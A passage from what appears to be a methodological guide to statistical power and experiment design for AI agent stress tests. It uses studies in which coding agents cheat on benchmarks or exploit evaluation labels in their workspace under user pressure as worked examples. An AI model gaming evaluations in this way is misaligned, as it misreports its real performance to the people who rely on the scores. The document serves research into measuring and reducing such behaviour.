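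## How many runs are needed on a fixed set of scenarios

The narrowest claim a prompt experiment can support is that adding a specific line to the prompt makes one model version misbehave less often on a fixed list of scenarios. This claim covers only repeated runs with the same scenarios, wording and model, so run-to-run variance is the only source of error, and enough runs can always show whether the claim is true.

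### The formula for two rates

Suppose the agent misbehaves at a true rate p₁ without the intervention and p₂ with it, and each arm has n independent runs. The standard error of the difference between the observed rates is

√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n ).

For 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.8 times this expression, squaring both sides and solving for n gives

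n per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, before rounding. For 90% power it becomes 10.5.

| Rate without the intervention | Rate with it | Runs per arm (about) | Expected cases of misbehaviour in the arm without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 | 27 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 | 192 |
| 20% | 10% | 196 | 39 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 | 45 |
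| 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 46 |

In the first two rows, a fall of 10 points from a base rate of 50% takes seven times as many runs to detect as a fall of 25 points. In the last two rows, detecting that an intervention halves the rate takes about 45 cases of the behaviour in the baseline arm at either base rate, but far more runs are needed to produce that many cases when the behaviour occurs in only 2% of runs.

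Experiments with around 50 runs per arm are common but can detect only large effects. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) gave two coding agents tasks from real repositories with no context file (notes about the project for the agent to read), with the file always loaded, or with selected parts of it. Claude solved 24 of 45 runs without the file and 25 of 45 in each of the other two arms. Codex solved 30, 29 and 27 of 51. If the runs were independent, arms of this size could detect a difference of about 28 or 29 points, but the largest difference observed was 6 points.

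The direction of the effect also matters when the base rate is far from 50%. tianpan.co's *Your LLM Eval Is Lying to You* (2026) uses the same formula to show that distinguishing success rates of 82% and 85% takes about 2,400 examples per arm. It also puts the minimum detectable effect with 100 examples at 10 to 12 percentage points. That is slightly too low for a rise from 82%, where the formula gives 12.5 points, and much too low for a fall, where it gives 17. The figure is larger for a fall because outcomes vary more as the rate approaches 50%.

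### Equal numbers of runs per scenario

The formula treats every run as a draw with the same probability of misbehaviour. When the researcher runs each scenario on a fixed list equally often, the true standard error is smaller than the formula gives, because every repetition of the experiment contains the same mix of easy and hard scenarios and the differences between them add no error. In the extreme case, an agent that always cheats in half the scenarios and never in the rest will show a rate of exactly 50% every time.

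The remaining variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the scenarios, where pᵢ is the rate in scenario i. This average equals p(1 − p) × (1 − ICC), where ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between scenarios. The researcher can therefore multiply the number of runs in the table by 1 − ICC. If the ICC is 0.5, roughly the average for software tasks in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 190 runs per arm instead of 385.

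The analysis has to use the same structure, or the saving disappears. With S scenarios and R runs of each per arm, the squared standard error of one arm's rate is

(1/S²) × Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) / (R − 1),

where p̂ᵢ is the observed rate in scenario i. This requires at least two runs per scenario in each arm. A standard error that ignores the scenarios is too large for the narrow claim, and the researcher will miss effects that the runs could have shown.

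### Repeated passes over a whole benchmark

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* arrives at the same saving by a different route. It treats the score of one pass over all 500 tasks as a single observation with standard deviation σ. For two agents whose average scores differ by Δ, the required number of passes per agent is

n = 2 × ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ )².

This is the formula for two rates with σ² in place of both variances. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents on open-weight models, rounds it to 16σ²/Δ² per arm. The table gives the number of passes needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level, using the smallest, median and largest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

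| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each pass contains 500 runs, so detecting a 2-point difference at the median standard deviation takes 4,500 runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 18,000. The formula for comparing two rates gives about 9,000 runs per agent to distinguish 34.4% from 36.4%. Half as many are enough here because both agents attempt the same tasks, which removes the variance between tasks, about half of the total, from the comparison.

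The small entries in the table need care because the formula assumes that the researcher already knows σ. A researcher who estimates it from the scores of two passes per agent has to use the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in that estimate. The difference then has to exceed 4.3 standard errors, rather than 1.96, to be significant. It's better to estimate σ from the individual tasks. If an agent attempts every task twice, half the share of tasks on which its two results differ estimates the average within-task variance. Dividing that by the number of tasks gives σ². With 500 tasks, two passes are enough for a fairly precise estimate.

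The formula also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this for each of their twelve configurations and found a significant departure from normality in one. They acknowledge that the test has little power with only ten scores per configuration. The assumption is still plausible because each score is an average over 500 tasks.

These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. Nine passes per agent can show which of two agents does better on those tasks, but not which would do better on other software issues.

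### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

When each scenario has one run per arm, the researcher can compare the arms scenario by scenario. In its guidance on the statistics of model evaluations, Anthropic recommends analysing these paired differences. Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed, as in the BAITBENCH experiment on the validity rule. For a fall from 60.2% to 54.0%, the formula for two rates gives about 1,000 runs per arm. Prasad and colleagues detected the effect with about 630, because the same agents attempted the same datasets under both prompts.

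An appendix to their paper gives the counts for the 552 matched pairs in which the two language-model judges agreed about both runs.

| | Cheated with the rule | Did not cheat with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheated without the rule** | 282 | 55 |
| **Did not cheat without the rule** | 27 | 188 |

In 470 pairs the outcome was the same under both prompts, so these pairs provide no evidence about which prompt is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 82, called discordant pairs. If the rule had no effect, a discordant pair would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 55 to 27 would be about 0.003.

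The estimated effect is (55 − 27)/552, or a reduction of 5.1 points. (The 6.2 points in the main result come from all the runs, including those on which the judges disagreed.) With b and c for the two discordant counts and N for the number of pairs, its standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/N ) / N,

which is 1.6 points. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give a standard error of 3.0 points and p = 0.09. Runs would have to be about three times as numerous to bring 3.0 down to 1.6.

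How much pairing reduces the number of runs needed depends on the correlation between the two outcomes in a pair, which is 0.70 here. Much of this correlation comes from large differences between agents and between types of task. Cheating ranged from 21% of runs for Kimi K2.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 16% on the no-signal tasks to 83% on those with overlapping entities. An unpaired analysis that compared the prompts within each agent and task family would achieve part of this reduction. Pairing may reduce the number of runs by much less in an experiment with one agent and similar scenarios.

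McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent. In this study seven agents attempted each dataset, so up to seven pairs share a dataset and their outcomes may be correlated. The main analysis resampled whole datasets and gave a similar standard error (about 1.7 points), so the dependence made little difference here.

To plan a paired experiment, the researcher needs an estimate of D, the share of pairs that will be discordant. The number of pairs for 80% power is approximately

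N = 7.85 × D / (p₁ − p₂)².

With the BAITBENCH figures (D = 14.9% and a difference of 5.1 points), this comes to about 450 pairs. Without pairing, detecting the same effect would take about 1,480 runs per arm. A pilot is the best source for D, because experiments with the same base rate and effect can have very different shares of discordant pairs.

In a small experiment, the test only requires counting the tasks that one condition passed and the other failed. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) ran an agent three times on each of 43 tasks under each of five conditions, and counted a task as passed if at least two of the three runs succeeded. Two of the conditions gave different results on only six tasks, and all six favoured the same condition. If each condition were equally likely to be favoured, the probability of a split this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. With five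 such tasks, even a unanimous result would give p = 0.063, so an experiment likely to produce fewer than six is unlikely to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

### Intervals for small samples

The calculations above rely mostly on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a normal distribution. Many stress tests have too few runs for this approximation to be accurate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested by simulation how often different kinds of interval contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 observations. The usual CLT-based 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come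 from resampling the data, also contained the true rate too rarely.

The errors are much larger than this average when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%, as rates of misconduct often are. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of runs and the researcher observes 100 runs. In 37% of such experiments the agent never cheats, so the interval is 0% to 0% and misses the true rate. In this case, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

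Bowyer and colleagues compare three better methods for a single rate. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed one. It contains every rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n ).

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly. If the agent cheated in k of n runs, the upper limit is the cheating rate at which the probability of k or fewer cheating runs is 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which the probability of k or more is 2.5%.

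The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the researcher believes about the rate before seeing the data. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the updated distribution after seeing the data is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval covers its middle 95%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. Their main simulations give the Bayesian interval an advantage because they draw the true rates from the same uniform distribution it uses as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When they repeated the simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the CLT interval, and often did better. A team that wants to be sure of never overstating its evidence may still prefer the exact interval, despite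 its extra width.

### A pressure test with 12 runs per level

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied whether a demanding user makes coding agents cheat. Their benchmark has 34 machine-learning tasks. In each, the agent has to improve its score on a public evaluation file whose correct answers are in its workspace. After each round a simulated user reports the score and asks for a better one, for up to 30 rounds. A language-model judge marks a run as exploitative if the agent used the answers as a shortcut in any round. Across 13 agents, 403 of the 1,326 runs were exploitative.

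The experiments on prompts were much smaller. Each condition had 12 runs, one for each combination of three of the tasks and four of the agents. One experiment varied the user's tone from encouraging ("Nice improvement.") to abusive and measured whether the agent had exploited the answers by round 5.

| User pressure | Exploited by round 5 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 of 12 (25.0%) | 5% to 57% |
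| Medium | 7 of 12 (58.3%) | 28% to 85% |
| High | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 43% to 95% |
| Extra high | 5 of 12 (41.7%) | 15% to 72% |

The paper describes a clear increase from low to high pressure and a partial reversal at the highest level. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.04 for the increase from 3 to 9 and p = 0.21 for the fall from 9 to 5. The evidence for an increase is therefore moderate, and weaker if nobody chose that comparison in advance, because four levels allow six comparisons. The fall could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 75% and 41.7%, detecting the difference would take about 31 runs per level, according to the formula for two rates.

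Fisher's test is conservative, as Bowyer and colleagues note, so a Bayesian comparison is a useful check. It takes random draws from each arm's Beta posterior and counts how often one arm's draw exceeds the other's. With uniform priors, the probability that high pressure produces more early exploitation is 99% when compared with low pressure and 94% when compared with extra-high pressure. The reversal may well be real, but the 95% interval for the difference between high and extra-high pressure still includes zero.

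The same agents attempted the same tasks at every pressure level, so a paired analysis is possible. For the increase, McNemar's test would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.15, depending on how many of the three runs that exploited at low pressure are paired with runs that also exploited at high pressure. For the decrease, the p-value would be at least 0.125 regardless of how the runs are paired.

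The experiment on explicit warnings had the same number of runs and a much clearer result. All 12 runs under the default prompt eventually became exploitative. With a line that began "Do not use public evaluation labels for training", only 1 of 12 did (p = 0.00001). With a softer reminder to treat the labels as part of a held-out test set, 9 of 12 did, which is not significantly different from the default (p = 0.22). With a base rate of 100% and 12 runs per arm, Fisher's test gives p < 0.05 only if the intervention reduces the count to 7 or fewer.

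The choice of interval matters for results like these.

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | −7% to 24% | 1% to 35% | 0% to 38% | 2% to 36% |
| 5 of 12 | 14% to 70% | 19% to 68% | 15% to 72% | 19% to 68% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 74% to 100% | 75% to 100% |

The four methods roughly agree when the observed rate is near the middle of the range. When it is near 0% or 100%, the normal approximation gives intervals that include impossible values or are too narrow, while the other three methods stay close to one another. The warning clearly reduces exploitation on these three tasks with these four agents, but the remaining rate could be anywhere from near zero to more than a third.

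The formula for two rates gives too few runs when samples are small. For a difference between 25% and 75%, it gives 12 runs per arm, but Fisher's exact test then has only 61% power, not the intended 80%. A common correction is to add 2/(p₁ − p₂) runs per arm, with the rates as fractions. Here that means four more runs per arm, which raises the power to 74%. For a fall from 20% to 10%, it means 20 more, or about 216 runs per arm.

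### Rare behaviours

Chen and colleagues ran one of their agents, Llama 3.3 70B, 102 times (three runs on each of 34 tasks) without a single exploitative run. This doesn't show that it never exploits. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing nothing is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a behaviour never occurs in n independent runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 102 runs, the bound is 2.9%. The upper limit of the two-sided exact 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/n, because that interval leaves only 2.5% at the upper end.

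The bound also holds for an average over scenarios with different rates, provided that each has the same number of runs. The rate in any single scenario could be much higher. With no cases in three runs of one task, the upper bound for that task is 63%. Llama could exploit one of the 34 tasks more than half the time and still have an average rate under 2%.

Finding no misbehaviour is informative only if the agent had a real chance to misbehave. In BAITBENCH, Kimi K2.5 cheated in none of its 60 runs on the near-duplicate tasks, which puts an upper bound of 4.9% on its cheating rate. But none of its runs on those tasks under the validity rule recorded any experiments, and Prasad and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had barely tried or the provider had returned empty or truncated responses. In their later reflection test, all 17 of Kimi's runs, across the three task families, recorded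 experiments, and it cheated in 12 of them, compared with 5 of the 17 matching runs from the main study. The 60 runs are therefore weak evidence of what Kimi does when it works on the task.

The same equation gives the number of runs needed to see a rare behaviour at least once. For a 95% chance of this, n must be about 3/p, or 300 runs for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs and 3,000 for one that occurs in 0.1%. A single case shows that the behaviour is possible but gives a very imprecise estimate of its rate. For one case in 300 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.01% to 1.8%.

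Testing whether a prompt reduces a rare behaviour takes even more runs. Even if the prompt eliminates the behaviour, Fisher's test needs at least six cases in the control arm to reach p < 0.05, since five against none gives p = 0.06 when the arms are large and of equal size. With a base rate of 1%, an 80% chance of seeing at least six cases requires about 790 runs per arm. If the prompt only halves the 1% rate, the formula for comparing two rates gives about 4,700 runs per arm.

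## How many scenarios are needed, and how to divide the budget

A team that adds a rule to an agent's prompt usually wants to know whether the rule will work on tasks the agent hasn't seen yet. Running the same scenarios more times can't establish that, so the team has to choose both the number of scenarios and the number of runs per scenario.

### The variance of the average effect

Suppose the researcher draws J scenarios independently from some source and runs each one m times per arm. The true prompt effect in scenario j is δⱼ. Across all scenarios in the source, the true effects have mean δ, which the researcher wants to estimate, and variance τ².

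With only m runs per arm, the researcher observes δⱼ plus noise. Each arm's rate has a variance of σ²/m, where σ² is the run-to-run variance (assumed equal in the two arms), so the difference between the arms has a noise variance of 2σ²/m. The observed difference in one scenario therefore varies around δ with variance τ² + 2σ²/m. Averaging over J independent scenarios divides this by J:

Var(estimated effect) = τ²/J + 2σ²/(J × m).

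As in the longer formula for all the sources of variation, the base rates cancel and more runs per scenario shrink only the run term, 2σ²/(J × m). More scenarios shrink both terms.

Suppose, for example, that the effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.20 (20 percentage points), so τ² = 0.04. Suppose also that the run-to-run variance σ² is 0.15, which is the value of p(1 − p) when an agent misbehaves in about 18% or 82% of runs.

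| Design | τ²/J | 2σ²/(J × m) | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, 10 runs per arm on each | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 5.9 points | about 17 points |
| 20 scenarios, unlimited runs | 0.0020 | 0 | 4.5 points | about 12.5 points |
| 200 scenarios, 1 run per arm on each | 0.0002 | 0.0015 | 4.1 points | about 11.5 points |

The designs in the top and bottom rows both use 200 runs per arm. An experiment that spreads those runs over 200 scenarios can detect smaller effects than one with any number of runs on the original 20.

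To find the number of scenarios for a given effect Δ, set Δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solve for J:

J = 7.85 × (τ² + 2σ²/m) / Δ².

In the example, detecting an average effect of 10 points takes 55 scenarios with 10 runs per arm on each, or 267 scenarios with one run per arm. Adding more runs can't bring the number below 32, because the effect itself varies between scenarios (τ²).

The factor of 2.8 is too low when there are few scenarios. The t distribution gives a factor of about 2.95 for 20 scenarios, which raises the minimum detectable effect in the top row from 16.6 to 17.5 points. For five scenarios, the factor is 3.7.

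The simplest valid analysis is to average each scenario's runs within each arm, subtract one arm's average from the other's, and treat the J differences as the data. The spread of these differences reflects both τ² and σ², so the researcher doesn't need to estimate them separately. With one run per arm on each scenario, the two runs form a matched pair for McNemar's test, so the test is valid for the wider claim as long as the scenarios are independent draws.

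### Miller's framework

This way of planning an evaluation comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic that brought standard methods of experimental design to tests of language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. The score on question i is then

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ,

where xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over many attempts and εᵢ is the random part of a single attempt. With n questions and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

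(Var(x) + σ²/K) / n,

where σ² is the variance of a single attempt, averaged over questions. In Miller's example, the chance of answering a question correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Going from one attempt to two cuts the total variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. Unlimited attempts would cut it by only two thirds.

For a comparison of two models on the same questions, Miller's formula for the number of questions is

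n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / Δ²,

where ω² is the variance of the true differences between the models across questions. This is the formula for J above, with questions in place of scenarios and models in place of arms, and it allows the two arms to have different numbers of runs.

Miller calculates that with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The formula is correct, but Miller sets ω² to 1/9 when the paper's assumptions imply 1/12. Scores on each question are assumed to have a variance of 1/12 for both models and a correlation of 0.5, so the two variances sum to 1/6 and pairing subtracts twice the covariance of 1/24. With ω² corrected, the minimum detectable effect falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The same correction reduces the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference,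 when scores have no run-to-run variance, from 969 to 727.

A prompt experiment compares two versions of one agent, so scenario difficulty will usually be more strongly correlated between the arms than it would be between two different models. That makes the effect variance smaller and repeated runs more useful than in Miller's example.

Miller gives another reason not to lower the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose the answers are true or false and the chance of a correct answer is again uniform between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the run-to-run variance but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single attempt is unchanged, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

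### The best number of runs per scenario

If scenarios cost nothing to make, the formula always favours more of them. In practice someone has to write the task, set up its files, check that the agent has an opportunity to misbehave, and test the scoring. Let c_s be the cost of building a scenario and c_r the cost of a run. One scenario with its runs in both arms costs c_s + 2m × c_r, so a budget B pays for J = B/(c_s + 2m × c_r) scenarios. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

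Var = (τ² + 2σ²/m) × (c_s + 2m × c_r) / B.

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two of the products depend on m. One is 2τ²c_r × m, which grows with m, and the other is 2σ²c_s/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

m = √( (σ² × c_s) / (τ² × c_r) ).

This result doesn't depend on the budget, so a team with more money should add scenarios and keep the number of runs per scenario the same.

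With $50 per scenario and $2 per run, the example gives m = √(0.15 × 50 / (0.04 × 2)), or about 10. The table shows what different choices of m achieve with $9,000.

| Runs per arm on each scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 | 332 | 12.7 points |
| 3 | 145 | 870 | 8.7 points |
| 5 | 128 | 1,280 | 7.8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 7.4 points |
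| 20 | 69 | 2,760 | 7.9 points |
| 50 | 36 | 3,600 | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 13.0 points |

Halving or doubling the best number of runs per scenario, m, raises the minimum detectable effect by only about 5 to 7%. This tolerance helps because a pilot gives a poor estimate of the effect variance, τ², and an estimate four times too high only halves m. The largest losses of power are at the ends of the table, where the researcher either builds scenarios and barely uses them or runs a handful of scenarios a hundred times each.

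At these prices, the earlier design with 200 scenarios and one run per arm would cost $10,800, six times as much as the one with 20 scenarios and 10 runs per arm. The same $10,800 would pay for 120 scenarios with 10 runs per arm, which could detect an effect as small as 6.8 points, compared with 11.5 for the 200-scenario design.

The best number of runs depends heavily on how much a scenario costs and how much the effect varies. The next table holds the run-to-run variance at 0.15.

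| Standard deviation of the effect across scenarios | A scenario costs as much as 1 run | As much as 25 runs | As much as 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 | 39 | 122 |
| 10 points | 4 | 19 | 61 |
| 20 points | 2 | 10 | 31 |
| 30 points | 1 | 6 | 20 |

Adding scenarios is a better use of the budget than repeating runs when a program can generate scenarios or an existing benchmark supplies them, when runs are long and expensive, or when the intervention is likely to help in some scenarios and fail in others. In the main BAITBENCH study, for example, Prasad and colleagues could generate new datasets at almost no cost, so it was efficient to have each agent attempt each dataset once per prompt. Running each scenario twice per arm would let the researcher separate τ² from σ². With free scenarios and the example's variances, this would raise the minimum detectable effect by only about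 6% for the same total number of runs.

Repeating runs on existing scenarios is a better use of the budget than adding scenarios when each scenario takes an engineer days to build, when runs are short and cheap, or when the effect is nearly the same in every scenario. It is also the only way to add runs when the number of scenarios is fixed. If τ² were zero, the optimal design under the formula would put all the runs on a single scenario, but that experiment could not show whether τ² was zero.

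Miller advises repeating each question until the remaining run-to-run variance is much smaller than the variance between questions. This suits a test whose questions already exist and whose answers cost almost nothing, but not expensive agent runs. In the example, reducing the run term to a tenth of the scenario term would take 75 runs per arm on each scenario, and the experiment would cost nearly two and a half times as much as the cheapest design with the same precision.

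### The design effect

Researchers often take the total number of runs as the sample size. The design effect measures how misleading that is. If all J × m pairs of runs were independent, the variance of the average effect would be (τ² + 2σ²)/(J × m). Dividing the true variance by this figure gives

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where ρ = τ² / (τ² + 2σ²).

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation of the paired differences, the share of their variance that lies between scenarios. In the example it is 0.12, so ten runs per arm give a design effect of 2.06, and the 200 pairs of runs on 20 scenarios are worth about 97 independent pairs. The intraclass correlation of outcomes in a single arm would be wrong here because it includes differences in base rate between scenarios, which cancel in the comparison. A single-arm value of 0.5, typical of software tasks, would give a design effect of 5.5 and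 greatly overstate the sample size needed.

Design effects can still be large. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, compared giving a model a plain list of changes to make to an R program with giving it the same requests as review comments, each attached to a line number and quoting the relevant code. Seven models attempted 36 tasks 13 times in each arm, for 468 pairs of runs per model and 6,552 runs in all. The review comments raised the share of correct runs by 9 to 31 percentage points for four of the five models that ran locally.

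The design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome.

| Model (share of correct runs) | Intraclass correlation of the differences | Design effect | Minimum detectable effect, 36 tasks × 13 | The same with 36 tasks × 1 | The same with 468 tasks × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-coder | 0.95 | 12.4 | 21 points | 21 points | 6 points |
| llama3.1 | 0.11 | 2.4 | 7 points | 16 points | 4 points |

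The last two columns are calculated from Lamberti's published figures and assume that any further tasks would vary as much as the existing ones. For qwen3-coder, 12 of the 13 repeats barely reduced the minimum detectable effect. For llama3.1, they more than halved it, though the same number of runs on new tasks would have reduced it further. The difference arises because on many tasks a model got the same result every time, and repeating such a task adds no information. In 82% of the combinations of model, task and arm, the runs were either all correct or all incorrect.

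Lamberti calculated a sample size beforehand, but for the wrong unit. The calculation used a pilot of 42 pairs of runs, treated the pairs as independent, and took the number of tasks as fixed at 36. It recommended two repeats per task, and Lamberti chose to run 13. The first analysis also treated runs as independent, but the revised paper replaces it with one based on the 36 task-level differences. Lamberti concludes that more tasks, but not more repeats, would have raised the power of these tests. However, the figures for llama3.1 show that repeats can still help when the intraclass correlation is low, although 13 repeats had already captured most of that benefit. An unlimited number would lower the minimum detectable effect for llama3.1 only from about 7 points to about 5.

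Even 36 may overstate the number of independent tasks. A program assembled most of them from a shared set of functions, and the 129 requested changes use only 26 distinct comment texts. If a way of giving feedback works well for one kind of bug, it will probably work for the same kind of bug in another task. The same problem arises when several scenarios in a stress test come from one repository or template.

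Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when Miller treated the questions as independent. Researchers planning such an experiment should count groups, and a new scenario from a new repository adds more information than another from a repository already in use.

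### When the independent unit is not a scenario

The same reasoning applies to whatever the claim generalises over. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) asked whether a model can improve its own scaffold, which they call a harness. They used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort each built three harnesses and revised each one twice, with feedback from five games. They scored every version once on 20 other games. They call a harness and its revisions a lineage, and the 27 lineages are the independent units because the question is whether models' revisions help in general.

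The two revisions raised the average score by 2.8 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). The change had a standard deviation of 11.9 points across lineages, so the smallest average change the experiment could detect was about 6.4 points using the normal approximation, or 6.7 using the t distribution.

How much repeated scoring would have helped depends on how much each version's score varies between repeats. Lehmann and Vahdati scored one finished harness ten times and found a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If every version varied that much, unlimited repeats would lower the detectable change only to 5.9 points (by the t distribution), because most of the variation comes from real differences between lineages. If the standard deviation were 8 points, unlimited repeats would lower the detectable change to 2.1 points.

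The argument against repeats therefore depends on a figure from one harness, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. They describe the assumption as untested. Another of their experiments offers some support. They scored the first and last versions of three lineages three more times each, and the differences they report imply a standard deviation of about 4.2 points per score. This estimate comes from only nine differences, which are too few to rule out a standard deviation of 8 points.

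The case for adding lineages is even clearer when costs are compared. Scoring every version ten times instead of once would add about $145,000 and, with a standard deviation of 4 points, reduce the detectable change to about 6 points. Increasing the number of lineages to 126 would reduce it to 3 points, for a total experiment cost of about $85,000. Scoring the three versions of an existing lineage again costs about $600, nearly as much as building and scoring a new one (about $670), because most of the cost is in playing the games. In the formula for m, c_s is therefore low and c_r is high, so one run per version is about right.

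The independent unit in an experiment can depend on the question. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared single agents with teams of agents in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. Each combination of model and service domain had 50 tasks, with three runs per system. This was enough to show that the team did worse on average, by 28 points (95% interval 12 to 44). They also asked whether the team's disadvantage grows as the single agent becomes more capable. For that question, each combination of model and domain is one data point, and the main analysis had 12. The estimated slope was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to 0.68, which is compatible with a steep decline or none at all. More conversations per combination would have helped little, because most of the variation was between combinations.

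### Power by simulation

The formulas assume many scenarios, equal numbers of runs, and a simple comparison of averages. When an experiment doesn't meet these assumptions, the researcher can estimate power by generating artificial datasets with a known effect and counting how often the planned analysis detects it.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used this method to study instruction files, which coding agents read at the start of a session. The file told the agent, Claude Code, to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". McMillan varied the file's length (25 to 500 lines), the instruction's position in it, the number of instruction files, and whether another file contradicted the instruction. Each condition had 50 runs, which in the main conditions were split evenly across five coding tasks. The whole study had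 1,650 runs across three models and two code repositories. A formula for comparing two rates doesn't fit this design, because some factors have four or five levels and a single run can produce from one to about 25 functions, each scored separately.

A simulation for such an experiment has seven steps.

1. **Write down how the data arise.** In McMillan's planned model, the log-odds that a function carries the comment are the sum of an overall average, the effect of the file's features, a term for the task and a term for the run. (Log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), a scale that keeps every rate between 0% and 100%.)
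2. **Choose values for the variances and the base rate.** They should come from a pilot. McMillan took them from the study's main set of runs, so the resulting power figures describe the finished experiment and could not have guided its size.
3. **Choose the effect to detect.** McMillan used shifts of 10 and 15 percentage points at the most extreme level of each factor.
4. **Generate one artificial dataset.** The program draws a random term for each task and each run, calculates the probability for every function, and draws a yes or no.
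5. **Analyse it exactly as planned for the real data.** McMillan's test compares how well the model fits with and without the factor in question.
6. **Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times.** The share of datasets with a significant result is the power. With 1,000 datasets and a true power of 80%, this estimate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.
7. **Repeat the whole procedure with an average effect of zero.** About 5% of the results should be significant. If far more are, the analysis is wrong for the data.

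The researcher can then change the number of scenarios and runs until the power is high enough, and try pessimistic values for anything the pilot measured badly. It's also easy to include complications such as failed runs or scenarios that share a template.

The last step catches the common mistake of counting only run-to-run variance. Suppose that, in the design with 20 scenarios and 10 runs per arm, the intervention has no effect on average, but its true effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points. An analysis that makes this mistake has a standard error of 3.9 points instead of the correct 5.9, and would give a false positive about 20% of the time.

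McMillan's simulations gave at least 98% power to detect a 15-point shift for every factor. For a 10-point shift, power was 99% for the contradictory instruction and for position, 82% for the number of files, and 70% for length. McMillan attributes the low figure for length to the test having three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of levels). That can't be the whole explanation, because the test for position has four degrees of freedom and 99% power.

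None of the four features had a detectable effect. For example, the agent added the comment to 60.0% of functions with a 25-line instruction file and 64.0% with a 500-line one. The rate was 63.7% without the contradictory instruction and 64.1% with it. The instruction itself had a large effect, as 67.7% of functions had the comment with the standard file and none of 524 did without any instruction file. The rate also varied widely between tasks, from 45.1% when the agent reorganised an existing sidebar to 84.4% when it wrote a button.

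These power figures apply to the five tasks in the study, because the planned model lets the base rate vary from task to task but not the effect of the file. McMillan writes that treating tasks as random lets the conclusions generalise across tasks. For the effect of the file, that would also require a random term for how much the effect differs between tasks. Lamberti includes such a term when checking the results on the R tasks with a similar model, and explains that without it the analysis tests the effect against the variation between runs alone. In a simulation, the log-odds for scenario j become

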